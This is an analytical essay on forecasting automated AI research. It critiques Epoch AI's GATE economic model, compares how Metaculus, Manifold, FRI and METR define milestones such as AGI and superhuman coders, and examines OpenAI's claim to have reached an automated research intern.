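*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, simulates the world economy as AI takes over more of the work. In this model, better AI speeds up AI research only by making the world richer, so that it can spend more on research. The model leaves out the loop at issue in the dispute over r, in which better software directly supplies more research.

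### Three modules and one line of tasks

The first of GATE's three parts, the AI development module, converts investment into effective compute. Investment can fund more chips, research into better chips, or research into better software. Better software improves every existing chip, while better designs only help chips made afterwards. Chips cost more when the stock grows quickly. At the default settings, adding 10% to the world's stock of AI chips within a year costs about 1.3 times the chips' normal price, and doubling the stock costs about ten times.

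The automation module converts effective compute into work. Epoch AI represents all the labor in the economy as a line from 0 to 1, running from the tasks that are easiest to automate to the hardest. AI can do the first tenth at the start of the simulation. How quickly it covers the rest depends on a version of Davidson's FLOP gap. With the default values, automation resumes when effective training compute reaches about 4 × 10^30 FLOP and is complete at about 3 × 10^36. Each tenfold increase in between adds about 15% of all tasks. A trained model can also do harder tasks if it computes for longer, up to those that would otherwise require a training run about 300 times larger.

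In GATE, tasks differ only in difficulty, so laying bricks and drafting a contract are on the same scale. Davidson's 2023 definition, by contrast, leaves out physical actions. Epoch AI assumes that with enough compute, AI without a body can replace people at every task, but concedes that in practice it would probably need equipment such as robots.

Once AI can do a task, GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" available for it by dividing the available compute by the amount needed to replace one person. By default, replacing a person for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest tasks and 10^24 on the hardest. The compute available for running AI at the start of 2025, about 10^28 operations a year, could supply 10 trillion digital workers for the easiest tasks or 10,000 for the hardest.

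In GATE's macroeconomic module, people, digital workers and capital produce the world's output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, the same value that Tadepalli uses for research. With capital held fixed, unlimited AI labor for half of all tasks would roughly triple output if all the displaced workers moved to the other half, and double it if none could move. A hypothetical planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximize the value of households' consumption over time.

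GATE has no milestone for automated AI research, and none of this requires one. A user can look up the year in which AI can do half of the economy's tasks, but not the year in which it can do a researcher's job, because GATE doesn't specify where AI researchers fall on the line. Davidson's 2023 model, which GATE builds on, does track automation in research separately from automation in the rest of the economy.

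### The research equation

Hardware and software improve according to two equations of the same form:

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H)

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, S | Efficiency: for hardware, operations per year per dollar of chips; for software, effective operations per physical operation | 10^18 at the start | 1 at the start |
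| I | Dollars spent on research each year | $100 billion at the start | $5 billion at the start |
| λ (lambda) | How much extra spending helps | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ (phi) | How much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| θ (theta) | A constant that makes the equation match recent progress | 0.192 | 0.0307 |

These equations have the same form as Chan and colleagues' growth equation, with dollars in place of researchers and φ in place of β. At the start, hardware efficiency grows by 27.5% a year and software efficiency by 70%. Doubling the software budget raises software's growth rate by only 10%, while doubling software efficiency lowers it by 20%. To keep software efficiency growing at the same rate, the planner therefore has to spend almost five times as much on software research each time efficiency doubles. For hardware, the planner has to spend about 1.5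 times as much.

The value of 0.14 depends on a conversion between labor and money. Epoch AI starts with an estimate of 0.4 for human labor on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. It multiplies this by 0.35, on the assumption that a 1% increase in spending adds only about 0.35% to research labor. (The table of defaults in *GATE* lists 0.0625 for software, but the explanation below it derives 0.14 and uses that value to calculate θ, so the table probably contains a mistake.)

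This conversion greatly reduces r. With labor as the input, r is 0.4/0.32, or 1.25, which is above the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. With money as the input, it is 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. Davidson's 2023 model also used 1.25, but as the return on spending, without this reduction.

Epoch AI chose to measure research by spending mainly for simplicity, because this avoids tracking how much research people do and how much AI does. Users who think human researchers will remain a bottleneck can lower λ. Epoch AI adds that total spending becomes a more relevant measure as research depends less on human labor.

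Measuring research by spending can include the work that AI does, which a count of human researchers would miss. But automation also changes how much research a dollar can buy. Epoch AI arrived at $5 billion by assuming 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each. If AI could do their jobs cheaply, the same money might buy the work of millions. In the equation, $5 billion has the same effect whether it pays for people or for far cheaper AI. A user could raise λ to allow for cheaper research, but the higher value would apply to the whole simulation, including the years when people still do most of the work.

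### The same research with and without direct feedback

Epoch AI describes GATE's central mechanism as an "automation feedback loop". Automation raises output, the planner invests some of the extra output in chips and research, effective compute grows, and larger training runs automate more tasks.

The extra output from automation speeds up software progress only slightly. If automating half of all tasks tripled world output, and the planner kept spending the same share of it on software research, software progress would be only 17% faster. The planner could also increase the share, which starts at less than 0.005% of output, but even 100 times the spending would not quite double the rate of progress.

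In a model with direct feedback, better software supplies more research labor without more spending. The table compares the two arrangements using GATE's starting growth rate and its φ for software. The last row uses Epoch AI's 0.4 for labor and assumes AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. No row includes a limit on software efficiency or a shortage of experiment compute.

| What happens to research | Growth per year at the start | After a 10-fold gain in software | After a 1,000-fold gain | Time to reach 1,000-fold |
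|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays at $5 billion | 70% | 34% | 8% | 36 years |
| Spending rises in proportion to software efficiency | 70% | 46% | 20% | 20 years |
| AI labor rises in proportion to software efficiency | 70% | 84% | 122% | 7.6 years |

The middle row separates two reasons why GATE's software progress is slower. Letting research inputs grow along with software cuts the time from 36 years to 20. The remaining difference, between 20 years and 7.6, comes entirely from using 0.14 for money instead of 0.4 for labor. A forecaster could treat research as spending, reject the conversion factor of 0.35, and get accelerating software progress as long as spending grew along with software.

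The last row understates what full automation could do because it starts with only as much AI labor as the present human staff provides. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million AI researchers, 400 times the 50,000 in Epoch AI's calculation. With that many at the start, the 1,000-fold gain would take about eight months instead of 7.6 years. In GATE, the planner would have to spend more than a thousand times the world's annual output on software research to produce the same initial jump. GATE therefore can't represent the sudden increase in researchers that starts the takeoff in AI 2027. A shortage of chips for experiments might prevent such a jump in reality, but GATE excludes the jump without modeling that shortage.

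### How far can software improve?

GATE also sets a maximum for software efficiency. As software approaches it, the model multiplies the growth rate from the research equation by the fraction of the distance that remains on a logarithmic scale. If the maximum is 10,000 times the 2025 level, this halves growth once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025. With a maximum of 10^12, the default in Davidson's model, it reduces growth at that point by only a sixth.

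Kokotajlo and Lifland give GATE's default as 10,000 and consider it far too low. In the appendix to *GATE*, the table of defaults lists 10,000, but the explanation that follows gives 100,000. Users can choose any value from 50 to 100 million.

Epoch AI calls the maximum highly speculative and offers three rough arguments for it. First, it estimates the least computation that could train a good image classifier, which suggests that today's methods use about 10^10 times too much. Second, it compares Davidson's estimate for training AGI with the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, which leaves room for a 10^12-fold improvement. Third, algorithms improved about 10,000-fold in the decade after 2014, and Epoch AI gives better than even odds that they will do so again. The default of 10,000 follows only this last argument, and an improvement that is more likely than not isn't necessarily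 the maximum. Epoch AI's own reasoning therefore partly supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's complaint.

The choice determines whether software alone could automate the economy. Suppose nobody ever uses more physical computation for training than the largest run at the start of 2025, but software reaches its maximum and AI gets as much time as it can use on each task. GATE's other default values then imply the following:

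| Maximum software gain | Share of the economy's tasks AI could do |
|---|---|
| 10^4 | 35% |
| 10^5 | 50% |
| 10^12 | 100% |

With the default maximum, full automation requires far more hardware even if AI does all the research. Adding direct feedback to GATE would speed up the early gains, but the model would still need a higher maximum to produce a software-only takeoff that ends with AI doing all of the economy's work.

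### Fast growth under stated assumptions

The economy in GATE still changes dramatically, mostly because it builds an enormous stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's summary of *GATE*, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. Even when Epoch AI assumes modest returns to hardware and software research, AI can do most of the economy's tasks within two decades. During automation, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, and most of the gains arrive over roughly a decade.

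With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, long before AI produces much of value. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it to simplifications, such as assuming that AI can perfectly replace people without robots. The planner also knows exactly how much compute it will take to automate each task, and it counts every benefit of a discovery, including those a private company could not charge for.

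Two optional additions make the planner more cautious. In one, it sees only a fraction of the return on research, by default an eighth. In the other, it considers several possible paths for automation and learns which is correct as training runs grow. Some of these paths stop before AI can do everything, but the true path always leads to full automation.

Kokotajlo and Lifland compare GATE with Davidson's 2023 model and conclude that having investment drive software research gives a less aggressive takeoff, though with slightly earlier dates. They don't explain the earlier dates, but the planner's early spending is a likely reason. They prefer Davidson's approach, in which better software directly speeds up further research. They also note that neither model is presented as a good predictor of what happens near or after full automation, the period AI 2027's takeoff forecast covers.

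Epoch AI presents the results as a qualitative picture of how investment, automation and growth might interact under particular assumptions, not as its own forecast of the economy, and it advises against reading them as precise predictions. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* describes GATE as a framework for exploring the effects of automation. Users can set the training requirement for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, and changing it produces a different future from the same equations.

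### Missing data and missing inventions

Two of the omissions that Epoch AI acknowledges push the results in opposite directions. GATE has no separate input for data, so the AI it simulates can't run out of training examples. This could make its automation dates too early, especially for tasks AI must learn through slow and costly physical experiments.

GATE also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. In the model, digital workers can produce more goods, but they can't discover a better battery or a new drug that makes the whole economy more productive. Epoch AI thinks this might make GATE's growth estimates too low. It kept the simplification partly because letting AI accelerate research in general can send growth toward infinity, which makes the planner's calculations fail.

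Adding this kind of research wouldn't necessarily make growth explosive. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation affects the production of both goods and ideas, and calibrated it to the historical record. Growth accelerates in their model too, but only slowly, because the tasks people still do limit overall growth. GATE includes similar bottlenecks but assumes that enough compute eventually removes all of them.

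Physical limits on training could also matter. Epoch AI cites evidence that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. If software reaches GATE's default maximum and AI takes as long as it can use on each task, full automation requires about 10^30 physical operations, which is within that range. GATE can't represent this limit because it treats all computation as interchangeable.

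### The case for broad automation

Kokotajlo and Lifland connect GATE's design to a wider view held by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on the model. Erdil and Barnett defend that view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, where they argue against people such as Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who expect much of AI's benefit to come from research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary and critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as arguing more broadly against the view that an intelligence explosion will come first and an industrial explosion will follow. Davidson and colleagues' three feedback loops follow roughly that order.

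Economists typically estimate that R&D accounts for only about 20% of past growth in labor productivity, and that an increase in capital per hour worked accounts for most of the rest. Erdil and Barnett argue that if AI follows this pattern, it will create more value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by doing research. Technology can still be important even if R&D's share is small, because new inventions also depend on infrastructure, tools and workers that R&D budgets don't cover.

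Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's value may eventually come from outside research, but reply that automated research could still unlock huge new capabilities quickly. Both claims can be true, because a software explosion that lasted a year could account for a small share of the century's economic growth and still determine how soon superintelligence arrives. The 20% figure is good evidence about where value has come from, but weak evidence about the speed of an AI takeoff.

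The second premise does concern speed. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research is no exception to the general pattern, because it depends on data and experiment compute, and accounting for this probably puts r near or below 1. Even if r started above 1, they expect it would fall below 1 soon after an explosion began, so software efficiency would improve less than tenfold.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that data and experiment compute matter but expect r to stay well above 1. They think estimates based on savings in compute give too little weight to new capabilities. They say Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the best chess programs. An old algorithm might likewise never match a new one, however much compute it had. This is a reasonable objection to the measurements, but it doesn't establish how large r is. Their position has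 also weakened since they wrote the reply, because the AI Futures Model has the equivalent of an r below 1 at Lifland's median settings.

Erdil and Barnett's remaining premise is that by the time AI can do a researcher's entire job, it will also be able to do most other jobs. They argue that most of a researcher's work requires not only reasoning but also acting independently, working with images and other kinds of information, and staying coherent over long projects. They conclude that using such AI throughout the economy would probably be worth much more than using it only for research.

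Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research requires broad abilities, but they expect AI to automate it early. Their reasons are that AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own work first, that they can easily collect data about it, and that it requires mostly cognitive skills. They add that coding has already proved to be one of the easiest jobs to automate.

The evidence on coding supports them only up to a point. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could handle the engineering but fell short largely in judgment and persistence, which are close to the abilities that Erdil and Barnett say the whole job requires. Coding could therefore be among the first jobs that AI takes over and research among the later ones. A clearer reason to expect AI to take over research before the rest of the economy is that, unlike bricklaying, it doesn't require a robot body. GATE can't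 help settle the question because its line of tasks doesn't represent research or physical work separately.

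## Forecasting-platform questions: definitions that must resolve

Unlike a user of GATE, a forecasting platform has to decide what it means for AI to take over research, because it scores people on their predictions and someone must rule on what happened. Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the price serves as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. All three need criteria that outsiders can check, but outsiders can see very little of what happens inside an AI company.

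### What an outsider can check

Judging how much of a job has been automated is laborious, even for ordinary jobs. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) proposes rules for estimating how much of a given kind of work has been automated. People now write their own emails instead of dictating to secretaries, so Sempere would call that work about 95% automated. Under his rules, an ordering screen at McDonald's counts as replacing a waiter, even if the waiter was more attentive. He admits that resolving a question under these rules might take a small research project.

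Secrecy makes questions about AI research harder to resolve. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that public evidence could arrive late if companies don't quickly release their most powerful systems.

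Question writers therefore tend to ask about a related outcome that is easier to observe. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* promises to avoid questions that are "impossible to resolve accurately". Its predictions include $45 billion in revenue for the leading company, a change in the mainstream story about AI, and AI that can do everything a computer science degree teaches. They do not include the superhuman coder, on which the scenario's speed depends.

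The RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed and preserved as a read-only archive, went further in this direction and appears never to have asked about automated research. Its topic page on AI R&D (2022) lists research priorities, investment and computer science enrollment. The closest question in the archive, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), covers contracts over six months. Budget records can settle it, but they don't show whether people or machines did the research.

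Questions that do concern automated research differ in who or what settles them. The difference matters in awkward cases, such as a laboratory whose agents do nearly all of the coding while people choose the direction of the research. OpenAI may be becoming such a laboratory. According to Fortune (2026), its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and the company describes its current system as working under human direction.

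### Benchmark scores

Questions about published scores are the easiest to check. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. FRI treats this score as a useful indicator of AI's potential to improve itself. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

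The experts' forecasts were far off, but the test had only 15 problems, according to a note beneath the Forecasting Research Institute report. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the number of problems that at least one model had solved. Forecasters did better in another survey, where Epoch AI found that the median predictions for five benchmarks related to AI R&D in 2025 were mostly accurate.

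A benchmark closer to real research is OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a private OpenAI test built from problems that delayed the company's own projects. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* resolves to the best reported result. In May 2026, traders gave about even odds that the score would be above or below 40%. The resolution also depends on what OpenAI chooses to publish. If the company changes the problems, the latest official version counts, and if it publishes no results in 2026, the question has no answer.

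The agents at the imagined laboratory would probably do very well on both tests. They would get the same scores whether people chose every experiment or the company had no human researchers left, so neither question distinguishes between these situations.

### Company statements

Some questions resolve based on companies' own reports, because companies know how they use their agents. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) covers two levels of self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The thresholds below come from Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, a copy of that question.

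| Level | What the AI must do | Metaculus forecast, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | December 16, 2028 |
| Critical | Fully automate AI R&D, shown by a superhuman research scientist agent, or by a generational improvement (such as o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | September 2031 |

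Only 45 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast, and even fewer took part on Manifold. Manifold prices from December 2025 implied that the probability of reaching High by a given date would pass 50% in the first half of 2028.

The imagined laboratory would easily reach High. It would fail the first test for Critical, because people still do a scientist's most important work, but it could pass the second on speed alone. AI 2027 guesses that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast, which would be just enough to pass. OpenAI could then report fully automated R&D while people were still choosing the research direction.

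OpenAI also controls the scale. An earlier version of its framework had a "model autonomy" category, in which o3-mini reached Medium. A model could reach that level by doing well-specified coding tasks in a toy project. The current version replaced that category with self-improvement, so a forecast of when a model will reach a company's threshold is partly a forecast of whether the company will keep that threshold. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) asks about Anthropic's AI R&D levels and gives August 2027 for level 4 and February 2028 for level 5, but only two people had answered by July 2025.

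None of the platforms seems to have a question on OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The closest question is Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run*. It resolves yes if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind officially states by the end of 2027 that an AI agent started and managed a training run costing over $1 million, without a person approving each step. The market's probability was 31% in May 2026, after almost no trading.

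At the imagined laboratory, the answer would depend on what "started" means. If a researcher asks for a larger test of a promising idea and the agent launches it, either could be said to have started the run. One run is also enough, so a company could meet the criteria with a single demonstration, but not by automating all its training runs without disclosing it.

### Judges and panels

Human judges can consider what a benchmark or an official statement leaves out. For Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026. They must decide whether the researchers mainly gave an agent one high-level goal and left it to review the literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and write the code. The market's creator has bet the founder of the company Archivara $1,000 that the answer will be no. In March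 2026, the market's probability of a yes was 11%.

One example of a high-level goal in the market's criteria is finding out whether training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. Thinking of that question may have been the hardest part of the research, but the criteria let a person do it. The judges should call the imagined laboratory's research autonomous if people there choose only questions like this one, but not if they also choose among the experiments. The judges would see only published papers, though, and a frontier company might not publish its best work.

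On most Manifold questions, only the person who wrote the question decides how it resolves. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* sets a deadline of January 2027 for better-than-human coding. Its creator later clarified that the AI must be able to replace any developer completely, including in designing and monitoring systems, but exempted technical work specific to AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic define AI 2027's superhuman coder milestone by the ability to do that exempted work. An AI that replaced every web developer but couldn't run a machine learning experiment would therefore resolve the market "yes" without reaching the milestone.

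When a panel decides how a question resolves, forecasters are also predicting what the panel will say, which can differ from what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report that introduced its expert panel after readers objected that it had not clearly distinguished the two.

### Measured rates of progress

Some questions are about how fast AI improves, regardless of who does the work. METR (2025) and FRI asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. The median forecast was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

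To measure effective compute, METR compares a newer model with an older one. It asks how much more computation developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. No single test can show when two very different models perform equally well, so the measured rate also depends on a hypothetical panel of experts, who judge how much each model is worth economically.

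METR and FRI then asked how various achievements in AI research would change the forecasts.

| If this happened first | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | Some much more skeptical |

The experts hardly changed their odds of a threefold acceleration when they assumed that AI performed excellently on month-long projects, but they considered it more likely than not when they assumed that AI had replaced human researchers. Because the same people gave both forecasts, this is unusually direct evidence that definitions matter, though it comes from eight people. METR calls some of the medians fragile and notes that some participants may have understood the threefold acceleration differently.

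The imagined laboratory would count only if it were fast enough. On AI 2027's assumptions, a fivefold gain in software progress would speed up overall AI progress about threefold, which would meet the threshold if it lasted two years. The pace METR later estimated for Anthropic, about 1.9 times its past pace, would not meet it. A laboratory with no human researchers could also fall short if it ran out of chips for experiments.

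A rate also doesn't show what caused it. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* asked whether growth in time horizons would slow for at least four months before 2026. Its creator noted that the recent speedup might come from the one-time arrival of reasoning models, which would fade, or from AI accelerating research engineering, which might not. Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* specifies the cause. An AI must improve itself three times in a row by at least 5%, choosing the kind of change itself, and the results must be independently verified. No human may intervene between cycles, so the imagined laboratory would not qualify if a person chose the next direction, however fast it was moving. Future Shock, which devised the question, predicts July 2027, give or take six months.

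### General AI as a substitute

Far more people have forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive than when AI research will be automated. About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus's question about the first general AI system, compared with 45 for its question about OpenAI's levels. Many readers therefore use the AGI forecasts as a rough guide to when AI will do its own research, but the definitions of AGI in those forecasts have little to do with research.

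The table's criteria for "weakly general" AI come from an early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The criteria for the first general AI system come from a copy, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The last column follows the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

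| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | FRI's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No separate test |
| Mental work | Score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam and 90% on average, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first try | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
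| Other abilities | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body | None |
| Availability | A public demonstration or a credible claim by the developer | The same | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
| Final say | The question's author and two AI experts, if people disagree | The same | A majority of FRI's panel |

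An AI could meet every requirement in the first two columns without designing a single experiment. Conversely, an AI that did all of a laboratory's research might not count as the first general AI system because it couldn't build the car. Even people who follow these questions doubt the criteria. On Manifold, traders can bet on whether a market's creator will judge it "absurd" to call the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI. In April 2026, seven traders put the chance of that judgment at 76%.

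FRI's definition comes closer to describing automated AI research because it covers mainly non-physical occupations, including AI research. But AI must outperform strong professionals in every such occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation where it does so, and research could be automated many years earlier. The definition also exempts 10% of the tasks in each job. Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning takes relatively little of a researcher's time, so choosing the direction of research could fall within that 10%. AI could then meet FRI's standard for AGI while humans still choose the direction of research. AI 2027's definition of a superhuman researcher has no such exemption and requires AI to match the best human, but only in AI research.

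### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

In June 2026, the Metaculus medians were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for the first general AI system. Later that year, they had shifted earlier, to September 2027 and November 2030. On FRI's panel, which answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The two Metaculus questions draw on similar crowds, so their different definitions probably explain most of the three-to-five-year gap between their forecasts. The seventeen-year gap between Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system and FRI's expert median is harder to explain, because the forecasters also differ, and different groups can disagree even about identical criteria. The Manifold copy of the question gave an expected date in 2036, but this is an average, so a few very late predictions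 can make it later.

The true gap is also wider than seventeen years, because the 2050 figure is conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The unconditional median is therefore the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different answers, but it adds about seven years to the gap.

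FRI's stricter requirements surely explain some of this. An AI that passes the four tests could still need years to do every office job at a limited price and convince a skeptical panel. But FRI's experts also expect slower progress on a measure that leaves little room for interpretation. When the survey opened, METR's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030, which implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months through 2026 and then takes at least three years to double another 1.2 times. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The horizon would pass eight hours within six months if it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April.

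Differences in definition as large as those on Metaculus would account for about an eighth to a fifth of the full gap. The real share could be larger because FRI's definition is broader than either of Metaculus's, but much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

### From one milestone to the next

The platforms' only direct forecasts of takeoff duration are of the time between two kinds of general AI. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), the main such question on Metaculus, is about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. In July 2025 the median forecast was 29.9 months, the middle half of the predictions ran from 8 months to 10 years, and forecasters gave a 12% chance to more than 50 years. By October 2025 the median was 32.6 months, from 332 forecasters. The October median for a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers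 questions, was 22.4 months.

These figures and AI 2027's thirteen months from superhuman coder to superintelligence start at different milestones, so the longer Metaculus figures don't necessarily mean slower progress. The Metaculus interval starts when one system can hold a conversation, pass school tests and finish an old video game. If a company reached that milestone a year earlier by training its model on the game, the interval would grow by a year even if AI research went no slower. The imagined laboratory might have reached AI 2027's starting milestone but not Metaculus's, or the other way around.

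The interval also helps explain the gap with FRI. Adding 32.6 months to Metaculus's June date for weakly general AI gives early 2031 for superintelligence. Medians don't strictly add, and the two forecasts come from different months and different numbers of people. But a superintelligent AI should outperform a 90th-percentile professional, so Metaculus forecasters who expect one in the early 2030s would probably expect FRI's AGI before 2050. For them, the stricter definition adds a few years at most.

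Manifold's versions cover only fast takeoffs. One, *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, requires both superintelligence and major social, political or environmental change within six months of the first AGI. In February 2026, the market probability of this happening before 2030 was 20%. A company that built a superintelligence in three months but kept it inside the laboratory would not meet the second condition.

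Another Manifold market relies on monthly polls of users instead of defining AGI and superintelligence, and the polls don't define them either. It measures the time from when more respondents say that AGI exists than say it doesn't to when the same is true of superintelligence. When the market opened, before the superintelligence poll began in September 2024, a third of respondents already thought that a weak form of AGI existed. If people apply the word "AGI" generously and "superintelligence" strictly, the market will record a slow takeoff regardless of how quickly laboratories make progress.

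## What OpenAI and Anthropic mean by an automated researcher

AI companies can observe automated research in their own laboratories, while forecasting platforms have to guess at it. The companies also write their own definitions, collect the data and announce the results. OpenAI has set two targets for automated research, each with a date, and says it has met the first. Anthropic estimates how much of its research its Claude models do, and separately tests whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

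### An intern by September 2026, a researcher by March 2028

OpenAI announced both targets in a livestream in October 2025. The Information reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. Chief executive Sam Altman called the September date "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

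Other reporters described the second target in stronger terms. The Decoder wrote of a "fully autonomous AI researcher" that could run independent projects. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Unveils Roadmap to Build a Fully Automated AI Researcher*, OpenAI planned for many agents to work together on large projects in science, software, business and policy, with little human direction. An AI that runs its own projects would presumably choose at least some of its own questions.

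On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first target. The company defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It describes the 2028 system as an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend.

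A supervised researcher is less than what reporters described, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI lowered the target or reporters had overstated it. OpenAI has since grown more cautious about removing people from the research. Fortune reported that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily on the day OpenAI announced the intern. In a November update, OpenAI added that its progress reports do not mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.

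OpenAI's two phrases match two levels on Epoch AI's automation scale fairly well. An AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close direction, much like the intern. An AI at level 4 completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, which could be enough to qualify as OpenAI's 2028 researcher. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It has not said which of these decisions the 2028 system would have to take over.

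Neither definition includes a success rate, a cost or a number of copies. On a generous reading, an AI that finished one in five three-day tasks could already "carry out" such tasks. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown applied a more practical standard when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That compares the model directly with a person, but it is one employee's opinion of his company's product.

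### Runtime, tokens and interventions

OpenAI's best-known figure is that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the running time of all its coding agents and counting every eight hours as a day. Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

OpenAI's figure measures how long agents run, so an agent that works for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full agent-workday. Fortune nonetheless described the figure as three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully interprets it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

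Even as a measure of quantity, 3.1 is far below what AI 2027 requires of a superhuman coder. That milestone requires 30 agents per human researcher, which OpenAI would count as 90 agent-workdays for each human workday if the agents ran around the clock. Each agent would also have to work 30 times as fast as a person.

OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents produced into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. In January, most went into research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but tokens are a poor measure of planning. A decision to abandon a research direction might take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment might take thousands of lines. Planning could therefore remain a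 tiny share of tokens even if AI did all of it.

The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases where the classifier couldn't tell. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

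These interventions don't disprove OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction and human interns need help too. The larger weakness is that OpenAI says its intern can handle work that takes a few days, but the success and intervention rates it discusses are for tasks of up to eight hours.

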